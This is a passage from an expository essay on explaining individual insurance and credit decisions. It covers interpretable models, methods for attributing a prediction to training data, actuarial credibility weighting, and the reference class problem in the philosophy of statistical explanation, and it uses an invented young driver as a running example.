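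Actuaries have built something close to this for car insurance. The model in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) prices a policy using a batch of other policies and their claims. It gives each policy's claims record a weight of v ÷ (v + κ), where v is the insured time and κ is a constant, so shorter records count for less. If κ were 1, a full year would get a weight of a half and six months a third. An attention layer, which sets how much the network draws on each input, then divides a total weight of 1 among the driver's own features and the policies in the batch. Padayachy and colleagues trained the model on 610,206 French policies and found that using the batch made its predictions more accurate.

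The insurer could use the attention weights to tell the driver which earlier policies counted most. Padayachy and colleagues warn against taking these weights too literally. The claims in the batch also affect them, so a policy's weight does not measure only similarity, though in a version with a single attention layer the weights could come from the features alone. A list of the policies in the batch would also leave out what the network had already learned from the rest of the portfolio, which the batch only adjusts. Tracing what an ordinary network learned back to particular policies takes different methods.

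### "For all 700 people where..."

One well-known credit model already reports a number of people with each decision. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, invited researchers to explain predictions of loan default. It supplied about 10,000 homeowners' applications for credit lines, each with 23 features and a record of whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Chen, Lin and colleagues entered a model that a person can read from end to end, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) and more fully in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

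The model cuts each feature into bands and gives each band points. An applicant whose external risk estimate, a summary score from outside the lender, is 63 or lower gets 1.799 points, and one who scores above 80 gets −1.094. Where common sense fixes the direction, the fitting procedure enforces it, so a longer credit history cannot raise the predicted risk. The features form ten groups, such as late payments. Each group k adds up its points and converts the total into its own probability of default, rₖ. A second step combines the ten:

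r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weights α cannot be negative, so a loan officer can open any group, see the points and follow them to the final risk.

This structure did not reduce accuracy on FICO's data. In the 2021 comparison, every model in the table below used the same banded features.

| Model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
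| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four are too close to rank. Banding also helped every competing model (XGBoost got only 70.9% right without it), so the additive model probably did well partly because its features were well prepared.

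Alongside the full calculation, the system gives each applicant a summary. According to one summary, the model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people whose external risk estimate is 63 or lower and whose revolving debt is at least 73% of their credit limit.

Such a rule has to meet two requirements. The applicant must satisfy it, and every past case that satisfies it must have received the same prediction as the applicant. To find the shortest rule, the software solves what mathematicians call a set-cover problem. It lists the conditions that the applicant meets, and each condition "covers" the past cases that fail it. The software then looks for the fewest conditions that together cover every case with the opposite prediction:

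minimise Σ bₚ, where for every past case with the opposite prediction, Σ bₚ × [1 if the case fails condition p, otherwise 0] ≥ 1

The variable bₚ is 1 if the rule includes condition p and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the invented driver's insurer calls any price above 500 high. The search then looks for a rule that covers him and excludes every past driver with a price of 500 or less. The condition "under 25" excludes all the older drivers, and "one recent claim" excludes the young drivers without a recent claim, who pay at most 482. These two conditions are enough, because a young driver with a recent claim pays 540 even outside the city. The rule therefore doesn't mention the city, although living there raised his price by a quarter.

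On FICO's data, the shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average, and the search took less than seven seconds. For 9.7% of applicants, the shortest rule covered fewer than ten people. The software can also look for the rule that covers the most people. When these rules had two more conditions than the minimum, only 0.2% of them covered fewer than ten people.

The 700 people share a prediction of high risk, but the summary doesn't report how many of them defaulted. It would still be true if the model were badly wrong about this group, just as every driver matching the rule above would have a high price even if none of them had ever made a claim. "High risk" also doesn't distinguish an applicant who is just over the line from one at 95%. Chen, Lin and colleagues call the rules summaries of patterns in the model's predictions and say that the rules do not explain its calculations.

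The lender already has the data to report how many of the 700 fell behind on their loans. If 560 of them had fallen 90 days behind, the summary could give the rate as 80%, with a 95% range of 77% to 83%, compared with about half of all applicants in the data. It should also give the dates when these people borrowed. Ideally the count would come from loans that the lender had not used to fit the model, because a model tends to look better on the cases used to fit it.

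The system does show a few real outcomes. Next to the rule, it displays the five past cases most like the applicant, with the model's prediction and the actual outcome for each. In the published example, the model predicted default for all five, but one of them, case 1479, turned out to be a good borrower. These outcomes are useful, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The software also picks them only from people who satisfy the rule, all of whom received the same prediction as the applicant. A refused applicant would therefore never see a very similar person whom the model had rated a good risk, though he may most want to ask about such a person.

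### Do readable models predict worse?

A lender or insurer has a good reason to avoid readable models if they are less accurate. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues think readable models often lose no accuracy on data whose columns already mean something. They note that most entrants in FICO's challenge built a black box and then explained it, even though a readable model could do as well.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also reports that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data, so matching a neural network doesn't show that additive models perform as well as boosted trees.

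In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared many more methods and datasets, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, were consistently best at predicting a number, but no method was reliably best at choosing between two classes. They cite an earlier study as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own study compares interpretable models only with each other, so it cannot show what a company would lose by giving up a black-box model.

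Other results suggest that interpretable models can predict less well. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, so the older models had evidently fallen short of what was possible. The new network itself performed slightly worse than XGBoost on three datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that the strongest networks for tabular data did not carry over well to interpretable modelling, and treated the trade-off as an open question. The weighted-average network of Miftachov and colleagues, less than a year later, partly answers that question, at least for people who are content to see which cases counted.

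Some of the disagreement is about what counts as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, studies additive models that include pairs of features, a class to which many explainable boosting machines belong. Researchers usually call these models transparent because they can plot every part. Koike objects that the plots are often too jagged for anyone to interpret or check against what they know of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, it matched ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. A model that people can check may therefore be a little less accurate, and a benchmark that counts every plottable model as interpretable will miss that loss of accuracy.

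For car insurance, the earlier comparisons of GLMs with boosted trees and neural networks suggest that using a GLM sacrifices a modest amount of predictive accuracy, though an insurer with many millions of policies might lose more.

A model can be easy to read without showing how much data it is based on. A table of relativities or a smooth curve for age looks the same whether it comes from a dozen drivers or a million. The insurer can print the policy-years and claims behind each factor without changing any predictions.

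## Can a complex model show which data a decision rests on?

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training cases changed a model's output. For the driver, it estimates which earlier policies raised or lowered his 675. Much of the research concerns neural networks, so it seems an insurer could use these methods to give evidence even after replacing its table of relativities with a more complex model.

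### Removing one policy

The simplest method, leave-one-out, is to delete one case, fit the model again and see how the output changes. For a plain average, this is easy to do by hand. The drivers who match the invented driver on all three features made 56 claims in 400 policy-years, a rate of 0.140. If the insurer deletes a full-year policy with one claim, the rate becomes 55/399, or 0.138, and a price based on this group alone falls from 600 to about 591. If it instead deletes one without a claim, the price rises by 1.50.

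A single record hardly affects a customer's price. If one stranger's accident could move it by a tenth, the insurer would have too little data to price him this way. He is likely to care more about groups of records, such as whether he would pay less without the policies from 2022. The insurer can find out by deleting the group and refitting the model. Refitting is quick for a GLM but can be very slow for a large neural network, and there are far more possible groups than anyone could test. Most attribution methods try to predict what refitting would show.

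### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a technique that statisticians had mostly used on small datasets and applied it to machine learning. For a model fitted to n cases, it gives

change in f(x) if case i is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(zᵢ)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the person, and L(zᵢ) is the model's error on training case i. (Koh and Liang write the formula for the error on a new case, but it works the same way for the output.)

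The last term, ∇L(zᵢ), is a gradient that measures how the error on case i would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. It gives the strength and direction of that case's pull on the weights, which is zero if the model already predicts the case perfectly. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error over all cases curves around the fitted weights. Where the curve is steep, the same pull moves the weights less, because moving them would quickly increase the error on the other cases. H⁻¹ converts the pull into the change in the weights it would cause, and the first term, ∇f(x), converts that into a change in this person's output.

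The pulls of all the cases cancel out at the fitted weights. Removing one case upsets this balance, and retraining would move the weights until the pulls cancelled again. The formula approximates that move in one step by treating the error around the fitted weights as a bowl with constant curvature. This works well if the case is one of many, the error is bowl-shaped (convex) and the original fitting reached the bottom.

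The driver's GLM meets these conditions. The table gives the estimated change in his premium from deleting a single policy that ran for one year and had one claim.

| Driver on the deleted policy | Change in the 675 premium |
|---|---|
| Under 25, city, recent claim (like him) | −1.63 |
| Under 25, countryside, no recent claim | −0.93 |
| 25 or over, city, recent claim | −0.70 |
| 25 or over, countryside, no recent claim | +0.14 |

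Surprisingly, the last row means that a claim by an older country driver made the young city driver's insurance cheaper. That claim raised the base figure of 0.05, but it also made youth, city driving and a recent claim look slightly less risky by comparison, and the second effect was larger.

Koh and Liang compared such estimates with the actual effects of retraining, using pictures of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, the standard simple model for choosing between classes, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, the correlation was still 0.86.

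### Deep networks and large groups

Later tests on bigger networks gave worse results. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and on which test case the researchers picked. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the reason for this fragility as unclear.

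Part of the explanation may be that the formula measures something different when a network has not settled at a minimum. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), it then approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit one case less well, while penalising changes to its other predictions. That effect may be worth knowing, but it differs from what the network would have learned without that case in the data.

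The influence of a group of records is hard to estimate even in simple models. The usual shortcut is to add up the influences of its members. For the 400 policy-years that match the driver, this gives an estimate that deleting them would raise his premium by about 14. Refitting the GLM without them raises it by about 17, the 2.5% mentioned earlier. The sum is too low because it doesn't account for the remaining data constraining the model's weights less tightly once the 400 policy-years are gone.

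An error of that size may not matter much to him. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the summed influences of a group's members correlated surprisingly well with the real effect of removing the group, across a range of real datasets and even where the errors were large. They also showed that the correlation need not hold in general. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved the match for linear models by correcting for how a group's members affect one another.

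The errors are more serious when someone uses the influence of single points to search for the most influential group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example in which a line is fitted to five points and the task is to find the three whose removal changes the slope most. Point A has the largest effect by itself, so a method that picks one point at a time starts with A. But the correct answer is the three leftmost points, each of which has a smaller effect by itself than A. Statisticians call this masking, which *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes as one outlier hiding the impact of another. If two brokers supplied an insurer with very similar young drivers, deleting either broker's policies might change little, even if deleting both would change a lot.

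### Training thousands of models

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used repeated training instead of the formula. They trained 300,000 small networks to classify photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images, and gave each network a different random half of the images. For each test photograph, they then fitted a linear regression that predicts a network's output from which training images it was given. Each image's coefficient estimates how much including that image raises or lowers the output. The regressions predicted the results for new random halves with a correlation above 0.99.

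They also showed how much a prediction can depend on a few cases. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make the network misclassify the photograph. When they mislabelled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

The obvious drawback is cost. At the speed Ilyas and colleagues report, 40,000 small networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, the 300,000 would take about a week. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, offered a cheaper approximation that needs only a handful of trained models, or up to about a hundred for the best results. It works in five steps:

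1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its fitted weights.
2. Compress each case's gradient, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply the established leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero.

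Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, now a common test of attribution methods. A tester retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and records its output for one case each time. The tester then predicts each output by adding up the scores that the attribution method gave to the training cases in that subset. The result is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, where 1 means the predictions were in the right order and 0 means they were no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached about 0.36.

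The largest improvement since then is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which computes the influence of each training case exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Because training involves chance, two networks trained on the same data can give different outputs, so earlier methods predict what a newly trained network would do on average. MAGIC fixes the order of the data and the starting weights, and predicts how one specific network would have turned out with different training data. A driver would want a prediction about the specific model that set their price.

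| Method | Test | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | Small digit network, one image removed | 0.86 |
| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, random half removed | above 0.99 |
| TRAK (Park and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, random half removed | about 0.36 |
| Best methods before MAGIC | CIFAR-10, random 1% removed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | CIFAR-10, random 1% removed | 0.96 |
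| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Gemma-2B, a language model, random 1% removed | 0.97 |

Only the rows with values of 0.25 and 0.96 can be compared directly, because they use the same test. The gap between datamodels and TRAK reflects differences in the measures more than in the methods, since Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on the datamodels' own score with a hundredth of the computation or less. On Gemma-2B, the older methods did no better than guessing.

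MAGIC works only if small changes in the weight given to a case have smooth effects on the finished model. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, although researchers can often construct a smooth version. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which checked scores of this type by retraining, likewise found that their validity depends on the training recipe. An insurer would therefore have to plan for explanations before training its network, because the usual training might not give reliable scores. It would also need scores for a great many customers, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats attribution for many outputs on a limited budget as a research problem.

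### What a case is worth, and how few would change the answer

*Data Shapley* (2019) values training cases with the same mathematics that SHAP uses for features. A case's value is the average improvement in the model's overall performance from adding it, over all possible subsets of the other cases. Leave-one-out can be unfair by this standard. If an insurer holds two copies of a useful record, deleting either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a value of zero. Data Shapley divides the credit between them.

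This could help decide how to pay people for their data, but it does not explain an individual price. One policy's data can improve the insurer's predictions for pensioners and have no bearing on a 22-year-old's price. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) adds that the values apply only to one fixed dataset and take a lot of computation if the data keep growing, as an insurer's do.

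*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) may be more useful to a person who wants to challenge a decision. It describes a way to look for the smallest set of training cases whose removal would reverse a prediction. The software estimates each case's influence on the prediction, ranks the cases, and takes them from the top until the predicted probability is expected to cross the threshold. An improved version updates the model's weights after finding a set and searches for a smaller one inside it.

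They tested this on five text classification tasks, using logistic regression. With simple word counts as features, removing the set and retraining reversed the prediction for 91% of tweets and 78% of film reviews, but for only 11% of student essays, mostly because the software rarely found a set for an essay. The sets averaged between 134 and 415 cases, but some were tiny. The model wrongly rated one favourable film review as negative, and removing just one training example, a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have corrected the prediction. Some predictions that the model made with high confidence also depended on small sets, so the size of the set gives information that the predicted probability does not.

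Yang and colleagues suggest that a student with a bad automated grade could dispute the essays in the set, for example because someone had marked them wrongly. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) develops a variant for this situation, which looks for the fewest labels someone would have to change to reverse the decision. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows a similar problem in economics, where dropping less than 1% of the sample can reverse some findings from high-profile studies.

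Deleting 16 claims made by people exactly like the driver would bring his premium just below 650, but this is a weak argument for charging him less. The search picked those 16 policies because they had claims, and removing accidents from the data would lower almost any rate. He would need an independent reason to exclude them, such as evidence that the insurer had recorded them wrongly. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that several different sets may have the same effect, and they tested only simple linear models.

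### An exact answer for some boosted trees

Insurers are more likely to use boosted trees than deep networks. *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) solves the attribution problem exactly for boosted trees that minimise squared error. It shows that every prediction from these trees is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, as in Miftachov and colleagues' network.

In a single tree, a leaf with 400 cases predicts their average outcome, so each of those cases has a weight of 1/400 and all the others have a weight of zero. Boosting is more complicated because each new tree averages the errors left by the earlier trees. But this only involves averaging and subtracting, so the prediction is still a weighted sum of the outcomes in the data. The software traces the weights back through the trees, from the last to the first. The weights always add up to 1, though some can be negative.

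Each weight is the amount by which the prediction would change if that case's outcome rose by one unit and the trees kept their structure. Two earlier methods for boosted trees tracked this quantity poorly, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.67. The weights do not directly measure the effect of removing a case, since the software would then grow different trees. Geertsema and Lu still tested how well AXIL finds cases whose removal changes a prediction, and it was the best method or statistically tied with the best on 18 of 20 datasets. AXIL is also fast, taking two minutes to explain ten predictions from a model with 100 trees and 10 million training records.

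With such a model, the insurer could add up the weights of the 400 matching policy-years and tell the driver how much of his estimate came directly from them, which would be close to real statistical grounds. But insurers usually fit claim counts with Poisson deviance on a logarithmic scale. Geertsema and Lu prove that the exact formula generally fails for boosted trees that predict yes-or-no outcomes, because those models start from the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm in a claims model creates the same obstacle. The formula also fails for ordinary neural networks. To get these weights, an insurer would have to use squared error and might lose some accuracy.

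### Language models: matching text and finding causes

Much of the newest attribution research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Someone who asks where a model's sentence came from may want to know which training documents contain it, or which ones caused the model to write it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) serves the first purpose. It uses a sorted index to search trillions of tokens (words and parts of words) of training text for the longest passages of the model's answer that appear there word for word. It then retrieves the matching documents and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The matches are certain, since the reader can see them, but a copied phrase may have come from any of a thousand documents, and a paraphrase leaves no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows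 that renaming the variables in computer code is enough to break a match into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source then no longer ranks first for longer snippets.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) addresses the second question. Because large networks do not meet the assumptions of the classic formula, it replaces H with an approximation that is easier to invert. The method estimates the adjustment to a finished model described earlier, rather than the result of training without a document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents this reformulation as a response to the original method's poor performance.

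An experiment by Park and colleagues separates the two questions. They trained a language model on short texts, each marked with the facts it states, and tested methods for finding the texts that had taught the model a given fact. Keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact, scoring 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained the model without the texts each method had found. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% without the texts TRAK found, by 10% without the keyword matches, and by only 12% without all the texts marked as stating the fact.

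They suggest that the model may combine facts. For example, it could learn which country has the largest pyramid from one text that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt. It may also pick up patterns of wording, so that a sentence about Bulgarians helps it say that people from Korea are Korean. Errors in the markings could also explain part of the result.

Later comparisons have not settled which approach works better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Its own benchmark uses invented facts, so the model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no method was best at every task.

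Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared a language model's probabilities for the next word with counts from its training text. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in that text and a certain word follows it 300 times, the recorded rate is 30%. For 20% of the phrases tested, the model's probabilities matched the recorded rates almost perfectly, so its output was practically a statistic based on a known number of occurrences. For many other phrases, the probabilities and the recorded rates differed widely. Izzo deliberately balanced common and rare phrases and used only phrases that occur in the training data, so the 20% figure does not describe ordinary text.

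Some researchers now design language models so that their predictions can be traced to training data. In *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each prediction is a mixture of a few learned prototypes, and training ties each prototype to a neighbourhood of similar training examples. This makes attribution about 500 times faster than for standard models with the same memory. An insurer with a model of this kind could count the claims in each neighbourhood, though Ley and colleagues designed theirs for text. The models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieve training examples that they treat as similar to their output. Like the case-based explanations described earlier, this retrieval does not show which examples caused the output.

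### From influential cases to a claim rate

Suppose that attribution worked perfectly and the insurer told the driver that the 400 policy-years of drivers exactly like him had lowered his premium by about 17. Those drivers made claims at more than twice the rate of the insurer's other customers. Their record lowered his premium only because they made 56 claims, when the model would otherwise have predicted 63. The driver could wrongly conclude from the result that they were careful. An influence score measures how far cases departed from what the model would otherwise have predicted, so a large group that behaved exactly as predicted can have no influence, however much evidence it provides.

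The insurer also could not use the scores to choose a supporting subset and then count the claims in it. Claims are rare, so a policy with a claim differs from the model's prediction much more than a policy without one. If every policy in the example ran for a year and had at most one claim, the 500 policies with the most influence on the driver's price would all have a claim. The claim rate in that group would be 1 a year, compared with the driver's estimated rate of 0.1575.

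The scores also don't show why the chosen cases are relevant. When Koh and Liang traced how an image network had recognised a photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like it. A driver who learned that his price depended on a pensioner's policy in another region could fairly ask why, but he couldn't find out from the score.

It is also unclear how well the methods would work on an insurer's or lender's records. The tests above mostly used images, text and standard regression problems, and none of the 20 datasets in the AXIL study covers insurance claims or loan defaults. Research on explaining credit refusals tends to divide the score among features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does this with FICO's homeowner data by comparing a refused applicant with applicants who passed. The main reason for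 the refusal changed when the comparison used people whose payment histories were more similar to the refused applicant's.

Attribution can still help an insurer's own staff find decisions with too little data behind them. Koh and Liang fitted a model to the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned, but the researchers deliberately removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. The influence scores did, because the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Someone who then counted the children's records would find a return rate of 75% with a 95% range of roughly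 19% to 99%, and a parent could understand from those figures alone that the hospital knew almost nothing about how often children return.

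## Which group of people should the statistics describe?

Four children are too few for the hospital to estimate a return rate. It could get a steadier figure by including young adult patients, but that figure would mostly describe adults. Anyone who reports the statistics behind a decision faces this choice. The reference class is the group whose observed rate is used as one person's probability. Every person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the records show the rate in each group but not which rate is right for that person.

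Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace the reference class problem to John Venn in 1866. They adapt a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in which the problem arises when a person belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group contains the other.

### One driver, several rates

Suppose the invented driver has held his licence for 18 months and drives a small car less than 5,000 kilometres a year. The insurer has recorded both facts but doesn't use them to set its prices. The last three rows of the table are new and, like the rest, invented.

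| Group that includes the driver | Policy-years | Claims | Claims per policy-year | Price at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 100,000 | 5,996 | 0.060 | 257 |
| Under 25 | 5,000 | 562 | 0.112 | 482 |
| Under 25, city, recent claim | 400 | 56 | 0.140 | 600 |
| Under 25, licensed for less than two years | 1,000 | 190 | 0.190 | 814 |
| Under 25, small car, under 5,000 km a year | 1,200 | 96 | 0.080 | 343 |
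| All of these at once | 11 | 2 | 0.18 | 779 |

The 95% range for the rate is about 0.16 to 0.22 among newly licensed drivers and 0.06 to 0.10 among those who drive little, so chance does not explain the difference. He belongs to both groups, and each rate is correct for its group.

The group that matches him on everything is too small to give a precise rate. It has two claims in 11 policy-years, so the range for its rate runs from 0.02 to 0.66, which would put his price anywhere between about 95 and 2,800. The rate for all drivers has almost no chance error, with a range of 0.058 to 0.061, but it is plainly wrong for him. The usual margin of error covers only chance, not the error that comes from differences between him and the rest of the group, so a broad group can look more reliable than it is.

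The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, points out that narrowness and reliability conflict, because narrowing a group usually makes its statistics less reliable. Using a model doesn't avoid this problem. Roth and Tolbert say that fitting a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically, and in a GLM the insurer influences the groupings by choosing the features.

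Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) treats it as the real obstacle to giving one individual a probability, under any interpretation of probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it "is not actually a problem", because people construct probabilities and an event need not have one true probability. Even if that is right, the insurer has to charge the driver a single price, and that price differs by 471 a year depending on whether the insurer uses the newly licensed group or the low-mileage group.

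### How actuaries weight a small group

Actuaries often avoid choosing one group. They average a small group's own rate with a steadier figure from a larger body of data:

estimate = Z × (the group's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the steadier figure)

The weight Z, between 0 and 1, is the group's credibility. The oldest method of setting it is limited fluctuation credibility, which O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on workers' compensation insurance. The actuary first decides how many claims a group needs for full weight (Z = 1). In a worked example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), the result must be within 5% of the true value 90% of the time, which requires 1,082 claims.

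Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the derivation. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with expected number μ, their standard deviation is √μ. A large count falls within about 1.645 standard deviations of its expected value 90% of the time, so the actuary needs 1.645 × √μ to be no more than 0.05 × μ. That requires

μ ≥ (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

A group with fewer claims gets a weight equal to the square root of its share of the standard. For the 56 claims of the drivers who match the invented driver on age, city and recent claim, and with the GLM's 0.1575 as the steadier figure, this gives

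Z = √(56 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.23

0.23 × 0.14 + 0.77 × 0.1575 ≈ 0.154 claims a year

His premium would be about 658 instead of 675. The square root keeps chance variation in the estimate at the level the actuary has accepted. For a group with 56 claims, one standard deviation of chance variation is about 13% of the count. Multiplying by the weight of 0.23 reduces that to 3%, the same as for a group with 1,082 claims and full weight.

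The actuary chooses the 5% and the 90% by judgement. If the actuary accepted an error of 10%, the standard would fall to 271 claims, the weight would double to 0.45, and the premium would be about 641. The standard rises if the insurer also uses the group's data to estimate the cost of claims. With costs as variable as in the Casualty Actuarial Society's example, full weight would require about 3,500 claims, and the driver's group would get a weight of 0.13.

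The square-root rule assumes that the steadier figure has no error worth counting. Bühlmann's formula, the main alternative, allows for the possibility that it describes the group badly:

Z = n ÷ (n + K), where K = (average variance due to chance) ÷ (variance of the true rates between groups)

Here n is the number of policy-years. If the GLM's estimates for groups like the driver's typically miss the true rate by 10%, K is about 635, the 400 policy-years get a weight of 0.39, and he pays 646. If they typically miss by 20%, the weight is 0.72 and he pays 621. This method suits his case better than the square-root rule because his complaint is that the model may be wrong about drivers like him. But the insurer has to estimate K, and according to Open Actuarial Textbooks, actuaries sometimes choose it by judgement.

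Credibility determines how much weight a group gets once the insurer has chosen it. He would pay about 733 if the insurer applied the square-root rule to the newly licensed drivers instead, and about 576 if it used the low-mileage drivers. The choice of group still changes his price, but by 157 rather than 471.

### What philosophers ask of a statistical explanation

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a good statistical explanation of a single event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel held that a good explanation shows that the event was to be expected with high probability. In his example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin, as almost all such patients do. But Jones also belongs to other groups, and recovery might be rare in some of them.

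Hempel's answer was the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose an explanation cites the rate for a group a person belongs to, and the person is also known to belong to a smaller group within it. The smaller group's rate must then also be known and must equal the larger group's, unless it follows from mathematics alone. "You are under 25, and under-25s make 0.112 claims a year" fails this test, because the insurer knows that the driver has a recent claim and that young drivers with one have a higher rate. Strictly read, the requirement also rules out every other group in the table that contains the group with 11 policy-years, because nobody knows that group's true rate.

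Salmon objected that Hempel's requirement lets in irrelevant facts. Someone could explain John Jones's quick recovery from a cold by saying that he took vitamin C and that nearly everyone who takes it is well again in seven days. This is true, but colds clear up just as fast without vitamin C. Salmon also objected that the wording allows groups that can be identified only by knowing the outcome. Drivers whose cars needed repairs after a crash have a very high claim rate, and that is a fact about the world rather than a theorem, so this subgroup would disqualify almost any ordinary group of drivers. Finally, Salmon rejected the demand for high probability. At 0.1575 claims a year, the driver has about an 85% chance of a year without a claim, so Hempel's account could explain a year without an accident but not an accident.

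Salmon's rule is to "choose the broadest homogeneous reference class". A fact is statistically relevant if dividing the group by it gives subgroups with different rates of the outcome. A group is homogeneous if no relevant division can be made without already knowing the outcomes. To estimate the chance that a man will be alive in ten years, one should use his age, occupation and health, but not his eye colour or number plate, because dividing by those leaves fewer cases to estimate from without changing the rate.

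Some relevant facts matter only because they are signs of something else. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but for someone who already knows that air pressure has dropped across the region, the barometer adds nothing. In Salmon's terms, the regional drop "screens off" the barometer:

P(storm, given both drops) = P(storm, given the regional drop) ≠ P(storm, given the barometer's drop)

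Roth and Tolbert describe a case in which ignoring a relevant fact was insulting. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black, but all of them wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so his clothes should have made his race irrelevant to her guess. A young driver could make the same argument against an insurer if newly licensed drivers had the same claim rate at 45 as at 22. Once the insurer knew how long ago he had passed his test, his age would not improve its prediction, and he could fairly object to a higher premium for being young.

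Salmon concedes two problems with his rule: someone could belong to two equally broad homogeneous groups with different rates, and people often don't know whether a group is homogeneous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, his model also requires that outcomes are not fully determined in advance. If prior causes settled every accident, the only homogeneous groups would be those in which everybody crashes or nobody does, and a claim rate of 14% would always mean that information was missing. In practice, an insurer can show that a group breaks the rule by finding a relevant division, but with finite data it can never show that no such division remains.

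### Margins of error for one person

Some psychologists go further and argue that group statistics are too imprecise to use on individuals at all. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) defended this position for tools that predict violence, which come from data on groups but inform life-and-death decisions about individuals. In the fifth of one scoring guide's nine risk categories, 41 of 116 offenders (35%) had committed another violent act. They gave a 95% range of 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for an individual in it, and concluded that margins of this size made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

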